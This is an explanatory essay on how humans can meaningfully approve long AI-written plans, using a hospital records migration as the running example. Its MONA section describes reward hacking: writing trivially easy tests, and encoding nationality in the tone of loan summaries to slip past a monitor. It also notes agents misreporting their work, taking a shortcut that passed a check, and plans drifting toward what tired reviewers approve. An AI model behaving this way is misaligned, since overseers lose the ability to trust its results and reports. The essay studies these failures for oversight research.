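# How humans can meaningfully approve long plans they cannot fully check

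## Long plans and why nobody can read all of them

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands, changing a database or sending a message. Before a large job, many agents write a plan, which a person approves or sends back. Engineers, builders and hospital managers were submitting plans to someone with the authority to refuse them long before AI. A human planner usually spends more time writing a plan than the reviewer needs to read it, but an AI agent can write a plan within minutes that is too long for the reviewer to read in a week.

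A plan is a set of steps, with the dependencies among them, that a planner proposes to reach a stated goal. A step is one piece of work that someone or something can complete. A step has a dependency on another when it needs that step's result, timing or resources. A flaw is anything that would make the plan fail or cause harm when carried out, including things the plan doesn't mention, such as a missing step or an unstated false assumption.

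A plan says how to reach a goal, while the goal itself names only the state of affairs somebody wants. A list of tasks is closer to a plan, but it can omit which tasks have to wait for others, and much of the difficulty of a long job lies in that ordering. A record of finished work can look almost identical to a plan, but a reader can compare the record with what happened, while a reviewer of a plan has to work out what *would* happen if somebody followed it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) explains that in programming, the developer's request states the desired change, the plan proposes how the agent would make it, and the resulting code records what the agent changed.

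Suppose a hospital group wants to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. An AI system writes a plan with 4,000 steps, and one reviewer has eight hours to decide whether to approve it. Most steps are small, such as copying one hospital's allergy lists, comparing the counts, pointing the laboratory's results at the new system, and switching off the old laboratory feed. The last of these steps depends on the one before it. If the old feed goes off before the new one works, blood results reach neither system for a while, although each step looks sensible alone. A false assumption can do more harm. If the planner assumed that patient numbers were unique across the group, but two of the hospitals had each numbered their patients from one, every copying step would run without an error message and the new system would merge the records of different patients.

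### Reading time

At one minute per step, the reviewer needs about 67 hours to check all 4,000 steps. In eight hours, the reviewer can check 480 steps, or 12% of the plan. Even 12% is probably too high, because one minute is plenty for "compare the counts" but much too little for a step that depends on how the laboratory's software behaves when it loses its connection.

Reading steps one at a time also misses conflicts between them, like the one over the laboratory feed. Among 4,000 steps there are 4,000 × 3,999 / 2 = 7,998,000 possible pairs. At a minute per pair, a reviewer who worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would finish in about 67 years. The steps in nearly all of those pairs are unrelated, and a good plan lists the dependencies that matter. If each step depended on three others, the list would have 12,000 entries, which a reviewer could read in 200 hours at the same rate.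 But a dependency the planner overlooked won't be on the list, and a reviewer who reads only part of the plan is unlikely to find it. A reviewer who picks 480 steps at random has a 12% chance of reading any given step, but only a 1.4% chance of reading both steps of any given pair.

Nine reviewers could read the whole plan in a day, but they would help much less with checking pairs of steps. If they divided the plan equally, about 89% of the pairs would be split between two reviewers. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, makes a related distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense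 only to someone who knows what came before. Enough reviewers could check four thousand unconnected steps by dividing them up, but when the steps depend on one another, someone has to consider them together, and there are too many for any one reviewer to keep in mind.

### Why a flawless plan is the wrong demand

One response is to require the planner to produce a plan without flaws. Suppose the planner gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. A 4,000-step plan will then contain 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 flaws on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.999^4000, or about 1.8%. A hospital group that followed this rule would have to refuse about 98 of every 100 plans. Even if the planner got each step right 99.99% of the time, the chance of a flawless plan would be only 67%. To raise that chance to 95%, the planner could get no more than about one step in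 78,000 wrong.

These figures illustrate how small error rates add up. They are not an estimate for any real planner, and both the 99.9% and the hospital group are invented. The 1.8% also assumes that errors are independent. Mistakes in plans probably cluster, because many steps rest on the same belief, as the copying steps do on the patient numbers. In the extreme case, the 4,000 steps form 100 groups of 40, and all the steps in a group are right or wrong together. The average is still four wrong steps per plan, but the probability of a flawless plan rises from 1.8% to 0.999^100, or about 90%, and most of the remaining plans have forty wrong steps.

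The calculation also uses the same error rate for every step, although copying a table is surely safer than switching over a live laboratory feed. It counts only flaws within single steps; including missing steps and overlooked dependencies would raise the number. It also leaves out repairs during execution, such as rerunning a copy after the counts show that it failed.

Clustering makes a flawless plan more likely, at least in theory, but demanding one is still unreasonable because the reviewer could not confirm in eight hours that a plan was flawless. The demand also treats a misspelt label and a merged patient record as equal grounds for refusal, even though many plans that work well contain small mistakes. The hospital group needs to know whether this plan contains one of the few flaws that would hurt a patient or permanently lose data, and whether eight hours of review would be likely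 to reveal it.

### How coding agents present plans

Today, people approve AI plans most visibly in programming. The main coding agents have a *plan mode*, in which the agent studies the existing code and proposes changes before making any. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, the model reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass all permission checks. The user's main choices are then to approve the plan and let the agent work in "auto mode", approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan directly in a text editor.

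The choice between the first two options matters more than is apparent from the menu. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request or touch unfamiliar infrastructure. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in this mode unless the user or their organisation has set a different one. A user can therefore approve the plan and give up routine human review of the actions that follow with a single keystroke. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

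Other products work in much the same way. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, produces a plan file that the developer can edit or approve before the agent starts. According to a forum reply to jon.power in *Plan Mode in Codex. Similar to Claude code*, a developer can have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inspect the project, ask clarifying questions and propose a plan for the changes and their testing. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that can start planning unprompted when a task looks ambiguous, and xAI advises users to skip the mode for renames and obvious bug fixes.

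This process usually produces a single text file that the developer and the agent refine in conversation. Some tools, including GitHub's Spec Kit and Kiro, split it into linked documents. In the sequence Felder and colleagues describe, the agent writes a specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and the developer reviews each document before the agent generates the next. In the hospital case, the specification might require that no patient's record be unavailable for more than ten minutes, the technical plan might choose to move one hospital at a time, and the task list would hold the 4,000 steps. The reviewer could read the first two documents in full. But any error the reviewer misses in them can carry over into the task list, and the patient-number assumption might appear in the specification as half a sentence, or not at all.

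### Plan, action, result

A person can examine an agent's plan before approving it, its actions as it works, or the result. These three kinds of review are easy to confuse because the same tool often offers all of them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The developers kept control in four ways: they configured the agent before giving it a task, worked out plans with it, watched it run, and reviewed what it had produced. The last three correspond to the three kinds of review, while configuration sets rules before there is any specific work to judge.

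Reviews of the plan, of single actions and of the result check different things. Someone who reviews the plan can see the whole course of the work and change it easily, but can judge only what is intended. Someone who approves single actions sees the actual command when it is about to run, but very little of its context. An administrator asked whether the agent may switch off the old laboratory feed cannot tell from the request whether the new feed works. Someone who reviews the result has the best evidence, because the work exists and people can test it, but the review comes too late for anything they cannot undo. Developers can often wait for the result because they can discard bad code. The hospital group can restore a database from a backup, but it can't take back a dose that a doctor prescribed from a merged record.

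Felder and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers rarely watched their agents run and sometimes treated the plan as a proxy for the work. They assumed the agent had followed the plan so that they could spend less effort on the code. This approach relies heavily on a document that the reviewer has often only skimmed.

### How long the tasks are, and how long the plans

The length of tasks that agents can complete is growing quickly. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6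 months.

That measure counts hours of human work. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. This makes the reviewer's job harder, because work piles up faster than a person would produce it. The exact time horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

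METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and everyday work is messier. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can now do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because an agent can manage some very long tasks and still fail at many short ones. Suppose each step of the hospital plan takes a skilled person fifteen minutes. The whole job would then take 1,000 hours, which is a little over five doublings from 27 hours. Agents would get there in about a year and a half if the trend held and carried over to hospital systems, which nobody has shown.

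The plans that people see today are much shorter than the 4,000-step hospital plan. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub in May 2026 for plan files in the folders that coding agents use. They found 85, in ten projects. The average plan had 876 words, about four minutes' reading, and the longest had 5,227. At twenty words a step, the hospital plan would have 80,000 words, about fifteen times as many as the longest file. The sample is narrow, because 66 of the 85 files came from one project and many plans never leave the developer's own machine. Some companies may already show their staff far larger plans. On this evidence, though, the plan that a person approves today is usually a page or two long, and a 4,000-step plan is a projection of where longer tasks may lead.

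A short plan can still cover a large job. A developer who approved an average-sized plan for a 27-hour task would have about 32 words describing each hour of skilled work. "Migrate the laboratory data" could be one line in such a plan or two hundred steps in a longer one. The conflict over the old feed could be present in either, but the one-line version has no step where the reviewer could catch it.

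## What makes an approval meaningful

At the end of the eight hours, the hospital group's reviewer must approve the migration plan or send it back without having read most of its steps. An approval like this can still be meaningful if it is informed, discriminating, effective and limited.

An approval is *informed* if the reviewer understands the plan's goal, the assumptions that many steps share, the steps nobody can undo, and the reasons to trust the parts they have not read. It is *discriminating* if the reviewer would probably not have approved a seriously flawed plan. It is *effective* if work waits for the decision, a refusal stops the work, and the agent carries out the plan that the reviewer saw. It is *limited* if it states which actions, resources and circumstances it covers.

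An approval can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A reviewer may understand the laboratory problem and sign anyway because the licence for the old system expires on Friday. That approval is informed, but it doesn't discriminate. A careful refusal doesn't stop the migration if it goes to a mailbox nobody opens. If the reviewer approves "the migration" in March without stating limits, someone may cite that approval in June as permission to delete the old database.

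The first condition, understanding, matters even if a reviewer reliably turns down bad plans. Suppose the reviewer signs whenever a checking program shows a green light. The approvals then separate good plans from bad exactly as well as the program does, and the reviewer adds nothing. If the program's designers considered only single hospitals, it might never check for patient numbers that clash between hospitals, and this reviewer would have no way of noticing.

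### Verification, consent and blame

Verifying a plan establishes that it has some stated property, for example that no step starts before the steps it depends on. Approving it is a decision to go ahead. A reviewer can verify the order of every step and still refuse because the switchover falls in the worst week of the flu season. Reviewers also approve plans that nobody has fully verified, and accept the remaining risk. The hospital plan, for example, could pass every check on ordering and still merge different patients' records.

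Consent is permission from the people whose rights or interests are at stake, and giving it doesn't certify that the action is wise. A patient can consent to a risky operation, for example. The reviewer can't consent on the patients' behalf, and even a consent form from every patient wouldn't help the reviewer tell whether blood results will keep arriving.

Taking the blame is different again, because an organisation can make someone answerable for a failure without giving them any means of preventing it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, applies Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zones" to people in this position. They absorb the blame for a failure that others shaped, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a collision. The prospect of blame may make a reviewer read more carefully, but it doesn't give them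 more time, and it can lead a nervous reviewer to refuse sound plans as well as flawed ones.

### How much an approval should raise confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes "discriminating" exact. Suppose that 80% of the plans a reviewer receives are sound and 20% are seriously flawed. The reviewer approves 95% of the sound plans and 50% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they approve 760 of the 800 sound ones and 100 of the 200 flawed ones, so 760 of the 860 approved plans are sound:

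P(sound | approved) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.76 / 0.86 ≈ 88%

The approval has raised confidence in the plan from 80% to about 88%. If the reviewer approved flawed plans at the same 95% rate as sound ones, they would approve 760 sound plans and 190 flawed ones. Confidence would stay at 80%, because a rubber-stamped approval gives no information about the plan.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the review, the odds that the plan is sound are 4 to 1. An approval multiplies them by the ratio of the approval rate for sound plans to the rate for flawed ones, 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, which gives 7.6 to 1. If the ratio is 1, the review has added nothing, however strict it was. A reviewer who approves 10% of sound plans and 10% of flawed ones is therefore a rubber stamp on this definition, despite rejecting most plans. For an approval to raise confidence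 from 80% to 95%, the reviewer in the example could approve at most 20% of flawed plans. For 99%, the limit is just under 4%.

Refusals by the same reviewer are more informative than approvals. The reviewer refuses 40 sound plans and 100 flawed ones, so a refusal raises the probability of a serious flaw from 20% to 71%. The planner's record also matters a great deal. This reviewer's approval raises the probability that a plan is sound to 99.5% if 99% of the planner's plans are sound, but only to 66% if half are.

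Suppose the reviewer of the hospital plan spends a day reading 480 steps chosen at random and recognises any flaw in them. If the plan has one serious flaw, confined to a single step, they will miss it 88% of the time. Their approval therefore raises confidence in the plan only from 80% to about 82%, so they need a better method than reading steps at random.

These rates are invented, but experimenters can measure real ones by planting flaws in plans. The calculation also assumes the rates stay constant, but they may change if someone trains the planner on the reviewer's decisions.

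### Approval before action and approval as a training reward

The hospital reviewer's approval is a gate, because the agent can't start work without it. Approval can also be a score that an AI system learns from. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a design of this general kind in 2014, called *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* compares this design with a goal-directed agent, which maximises a utility function, a numerical score for how well things turn out.

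An approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer considered good, which may not be the moves that win. Its play would be limited by the skill of the program or the overseer, whichever was weaker. But the overseer would only have to judge the next action rather than specify everything they want from the world, and the agent would have less reason to pursue an outcome by means the overseer would reject.

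*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, develops a related idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method modifies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow, which teaches the model to plan ahead. It can also teach *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Some of these hacks take several steps to set up.

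MONA changes how an action earns credit:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer scores it without waiting to see its consequences. The score includes an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to that score alone. Rewards from later steps don't count towards it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a), where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer could see in advance why they would.

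Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so it scored highly even though its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its code was better. In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loans from its own summaries. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, making the same finances sound shakier for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA-trained model scored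 about as well as possible without using nationality. The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent learned to block a camera and collect its reward twice under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

The researchers then made approval depend on outcomes again. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model finish the job from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. MONA works only if the overseer scores an action on whether it looks like a good idea, before the results are in. A hospital group can still use results to judge how reliable a planner is, as the Bayes calculation requires, but rewarding the planner for them can bring the hacking back.

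MONA doesn't prevent a bad action that looks good on its own, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A 4,000-step plan submitted as one document is one very large action, and MONA doesn't protect against flaws in it that the reviewer can't see. MONA can also reduce performance. The agent would probably never learn something like "Move 37", the winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, which they consider easier to monitor by other means.

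A reviewer's mistake at a gate lets one bad plan through. If developers train the planner on approvals, the same mistake also trains it to produce plans that get past the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and training on those approvals produces more plans like them. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it. If it happened, the approval rate for flawed plans in the Bayes calculation would gradually rise from 50% towards 95%, and a manager who looked only at approvals would think the planner was improving.

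### Can anyone approve what they do not know?

A sceptic could accept the four conditions and deny that any approval of the hospital plan will ever meet them. The argument is short:

1. A person can meaningfully approve only what they know.
2. Nobody can know a plan of 4,000 interdependent steps in the time available.
3. So any approval of such a plan is nominal.

The conclusion follows only if "know" has the same meaning in both premises. If "know" means having checked every step, premise 2 is true, since reading alone would take 67 hours, but premise 1 would rule out almost every past approval of a bridge, a budget or a drug trial. If "know" means understanding what matters, premise 1 is reasonable, but premise 2 no longer follows from the length of the plan, because a reviewer might well find out in eight hours what the plan assumes about patient numbers.

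The philosopher John Hardwig argued against the stricter reading in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He claimed that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to believe that someone else has that evidence. His main example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment, and many would not have known how their colleagues had reached a particular number. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any single member. On either view, a physicist who insisted on checking everything personally would know less. Likewise, if a laboratory specialist has tested the new feed, the hospital reviewer has a good reason to believe that it works, even if they don't understand the test.

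The sceptics' best answer is that reliance itself needs justification. Hardwig's principle requires good reasons to believe that the other party has good reasons. For a human specialist, these might include training, past results, colleagues who would object to a mistake, and a career to lose. For an AI planner, the reviewer may have only the plan and the planner's explanation of it, and both come from the system whose reliability is in question. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Adding people doesn't necessarily help. If the laboratory specialist just asked the same AI system whether the feed would work and passed on the reply, the specialist's approval gives the reviewer no further reason to trust the plan.

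This answer is correct, but it means the sceptic cannot object to a plan just because it has many steps. The objection holds only if the reviewer cannot find grounds for relying on the plan with less work than checking the steps. A record of similar migrations would be one such ground, and a trial run at the smallest hospital would be another. For some plans no such grounds will exist, and the sceptic is right about those.

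Refusing anything one doesn't understand also has a drawback. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano imagined an AI system that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with a physics argument people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things AI could do for them. The hospital group's choice is less stark because it can also ask for a simpler plan.

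### The merger agreement no director had read

In September 1980, Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, called a special board meeting on a day's notice. He proposed selling the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. The directors listened to a twenty-minute presentation, had no written summary, and approved the sale after about two hours. Copies of the merger agreement had arrived too late to study, and Van Gorkom signed it that evening although neither he nor any other director had read it. Shareholders sued, and in 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent.

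The directors' failure to read was not decisive in itself. In a footnote to *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Justia), the court accepts that a board need not read every contract word for word, but it requires credible evidence from the time that the directors "knew what they were doing". Justice Horsey wrote for the majority that the directors could have relied on their chairman's opinion of the price if he had reached it on a sound basis. But the chairman, Van Gorkom, had chosen $55 by working out what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, and had not estimated what the company was worth.

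The directors could have discovered this easily. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, was in the room, and he told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range and that his studies did not amount to a valuation. As Horsey notes, no director asked him why the price was so low in the range or asked to see his study. The court presumed that, if asked, he would have told them how rough his figures were and that most senior managers opposed the deal. This is mildly encouraging for a reviewer with eight hours, because the directors could have learned where the central number came from by asking a few questions, without reading the agreement.

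They also misunderstood what they had approved. They later testified that they had approved the sale on the understanding that Trans Union could accept a better offer and share confidential information with rival bidders. The court found neither condition in the signed agreement. In October the directors approved a set of amendments, again without seeing them. The text arrived two days later, differed considerably from Van Gorkom's description, and made it harder to withdraw from the sale. The hospital's reviewer could make the same mistake by approving the plan on the understanding that the old database will stay online for a month, when no step in the plan requires it.

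The directors had a stronger defence than this account may suggest. The price was 48% above the last closing price, holders of about 70% of the shares voted for the sale, and the trial court had sided with the directors. The investment firm KKR bid $60 in December but withdrew within three hours. Horsey answered that whether a decision is informed depends on what the directors could reasonably have learned on the day, regardless of what happened afterwards. The Bayes calculation supports him, because a reviewer who approves 95% of all plans will approve many sound ones.

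The case is a weak guide to legal consequences. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, it is the only case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for breaching the duty of care. The state's legislature responded by letting companies rule out such damages in their charters, and most now do. A Delaware court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today. The opinion is still useful because it describes what the directors should have asked.

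### The stamped drawings at the Hyatt Regency

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways, one directly above the other, fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts on the rods, so the nuts under the upper beams held up only the upper walkway.

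The steel fabricator's shop drawings, which workers follow to make and fit the parts, replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the ceiling to the upper walkway, and the other hung the lower walkway from the upper one's beams. This roughly doubled the load on the nuts under the upper beams, which now had to carry both walkways, though the change looked small on paper. The structural engineers reviewed and stamped the drawings, but nobody at their firm had calculated whether the connection could bear the weight.

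The engineers' stamp was effective, because the fabricator made what the drawings showed. But it was not an informed approval of the one connection the walkways depended on. It also did not discriminate between safe and dangerous designs, because without a calculation the engineers would have stamped either one. An approval like this can do more harm than no approval, because builders who see a stamp reasonably assume that somebody has done the calculations.

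Comparing the new drawings with the old ones would have revealed the change, but not that the first design was also too weak. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards found that the original connection would have held only about 60% of the load that the city's building code required.

The engineers argued that custom made the fabricator responsible for designing such connections. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this argument and upheld the discipline against them, which included the loss of their licences. They had treated their approval as limited by custom, but the law did not recognise that limit. The hospital plan has similar connections, such as the point where the planner's steps end and the laboratory vendor's begin. If the reviewer assumes that the vendor has checked this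 connection, the reviewer should state that in the approval, and somebody should ask the vendor.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal attempt to define human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output). They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations using a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

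These requirements cover much of what makes an approval informed and effective. They are weaker on discrimination, because Article 14 sets no minimum for how often an overseer must catch a fault. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer might still never stop the system.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The binding date is in the amended text of the Act. It is also doubtful whether an agent that plans a records migration counts as high-risk.

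### Duties without the means to meet them

Mitchell and colleagues object that oversight of AI agents now falls almost entirely on users, who rarely have what they need to do it well. Users have to do their own work while also judging the agent's steps, foreseeing the consequences and granting permissions. After enough prompts, many people stop paying close attention, which is called *approval fatigue*. The researchers add that supervising automation erodes the skills that supervision requires, a point they trace to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An administrator who has spent five years approving AI-written migrations without planning any may no longer know where migrations go wrong.

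Passi and Singh reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that overseers need knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over how it works, and the ability to intervene in time. Product designers tend to provide a way to intervene, often a pause button, but neglect knowledge and observation. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used a single fly to represent the group, and the answer happened to be close enough to pass. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. The "compare the counts" check in the hospital plan has the same weakness, because every count could match while the records themselves were wrong.

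The objection applies more to products than to the text of the AI Act, which puts duties on providers and on the organisations that use the systems. The evidence for lost skills is also indirect. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to write or code, and they offer no study that follows reviewers of agents' plans over several years. Their point about means is much harder to dispute, because someone in the hospital group decided to allow eight hours for 4,000 steps.

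Both groups of researchers want to move the burden from the user to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Passi and Singh ask builders to let a user click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They ask deployers to secure access to the agent's logs, specify who may halt an agent, and give overseers time, training and staff. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The hospital's reviewer could list the ways a migration might injure a patient before opening the plan, and then look for each one. This could help with missing steps, which a reviewer who follows the plan's own order is likely to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, breaks and rotation for reviewers, and not assigning the review to anyone who gains from approval,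 such as a project manager with a bonus for finishing on time.

Two of the proposals from Mitchell and colleagues address whether reviewers distinguish good plans from bad ones. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and it can watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to rate employees, and that people tend to game any measure that becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows the reviews are timed can leave the plan open on the screen without reading it.

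## Legibility: presenting a plan so that a reviewer can judge it

The reviewer in the Bayes example approved half of the seriously flawed plans. If the planner had presented the same plans more clearly, the reviewer might have rejected more of the flawed ones in the same eight hours. Legibility is how accurately a reviewer can judge a plan from its presentation in the time available. It depends on the reviewer and the deadline as well as the presentation. A professional scheduler may understand a network diagram at a glance, while a ward nurse learns very little from it.

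An experimenter could measure legibility by showing sound and flawed plans to comparable reviewers in two formats and counting how many sound plans and how many flawed plans they approve in each format. Asking reviewers which format seemed clearer is much easier, but people can find a plan clear and still miss its flaws.

Shortening a plan makes it quicker to read but can remove details the reviewer needs, such as the steps behind "Migrate the laboratory data". Tidy headings and consistent wording can also mislead a reviewer. They were weak evidence of a careful planner when people wrote all the plans, but a language model produces them whether or not it has checked anything.

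A more persuasive presentation can make an approval weaker evidence that a plan is sound, even though the reviewer might well prefer it. If a confident cover page leads the same reviewer to approve 99% of sound plans instead of 95%, and 80% of flawed ones instead of 50%, the ratio between the two rates falls from 1.9 to about 1.24. An approval then raises confidence in the plan from 80% to only 83%, instead of 88%.

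### Dependencies, the critical path and float

Builders and defence contractors have long had to explain plans with thousands of steps to people who can't read every step. They usually do this with a *schedule*, which gives each step a duration and links it to the steps it depends on. Software can draw the links as a network and calculate when each step can start. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (GAO, 2015) for people who have to judge such schedules.

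In the hospital migration, exporting the records takes three days, then a test load into the new system takes four, and then the switchover takes one. Staff training takes six days and must finish before the switchover, but it can run alongside the export and the test load. The export, test load and switchover take 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 days, while training and switchover take 6 + 1 = 7, so the four steps take eight days in total.

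The longest sequence of dependent steps is the *critical path*. According to GAO's *Best Practice 6*, it determines the earliest date the work can finish. A step's *total float* is the time it can slip before it delays that date. Training has one day of float, so if the trainer is ill for three days, the switchover slips by two. The other three steps have no float, so a delay to any of them delays the whole job.

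Now suppose the people who run the test load need the training first. Training, test load and switchover must then happen in sequence, so the job takes 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 days. The critical path has also moved, because the export can now start up to three days late without delaying any other step.

| Step | Duration | Float as planned | Float if the test load needs trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 3 days | 0 days | 3 days |
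| Test load | 4 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Staff training | 6 days | 1 day | 0 days |
| Switchover | 1 day | 0 days | 0 days |

A plain list of the four steps would look the same in both cases. A network also omits any dependency that nobody entered, but it does show that training leads only to the switchover. Somebody who has run a test load might then ask who will operate the new system before the switchover. GAO also uses training as its example of mundane work that can delay an entire programme.

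The critical path method selects steps by their effect on the finish date, which is a poor guide to the harm they could do. The hospital group could leave the old laboratory feed running for weeks after the switchover without delaying anything else. Switching it off would therefore not be on the critical path, and a reviewer who read only the critical steps would miss it.

But GAO's *Ten Best Practices* says unreasonably high float is a sign that a link may be missing or wrong. If the planner forgot that the old feed has to stay on until the new one works, the software would show that the switch-off could happen at almost any time, and the step would appear near the top of a list sorted by float. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* includes an extreme case from an air traffic programme that worked in six-month cycles. Seven activities in one release had more than 1,300 working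 days of float, or about five years.

### Summaries that lead down to the steps

A network with 4,000 boxes is no easier to read than a list of 4,000 lines, so schedulers keep several levels of detail. The planner could group the hospital steps into 200 packages of 20, and the packages into 20 phases. At a minute per line, the reviewer could read every phase and package title in 220 minutes. This would give them an outline of the whole plan and leave 260 minutes to read the steps in the 13 packages that worried them most.

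No level of detail is perfect. GAO's *Constructing an IMS* warns that an integrated master schedule (IMS), which combines all the work on a programme, may hide risks in the underlying work if it is too high-level, and makes progress hard to manage if it is too detailed. Consistency between levels matters most. GAO's *Vertical Traceability* describes this as keeping dates, status and scope consistent from the summary down to the detailed steps, so that a manager can see how a delay in a small task affects a major milestone.

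A summary put together by hand may have no such connection. Staff at US Citizenship and Immigration Services gave senior officials a tracking tool with selected key activities from a programme that had 18 separate project schedules. When GAO examined two of those schedules, it found missing or dangling links on more than 60% of the remaining activities in one and missing links on 40% in the other. An official who read only the tracking tool could not have known that its dates were based on schedules with so many gaps.

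A language model that summarises its own plan will probably leave out whatever it didn't think important when it wrote the plan. It is safer to have ordinary software go through the steps in each phase and calculate the facts for its summary line, such as the dates, the number of irreversible steps and the number of untested assumptions. The model could still write the sentence that explains what the phase is for.

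### How auditors test a schedule

GAO's guide lists ten best practices for schedules. A schedule should include all the work, put it in order, assign people and equipment to it, and give realistic durations. It should link hand-offs between teams, be consistent across its levels of detail, and have a valid critical path and reasonable float. The planners should also estimate the risk of delay, record actual progress, and keep a fixed baseline for comparison.

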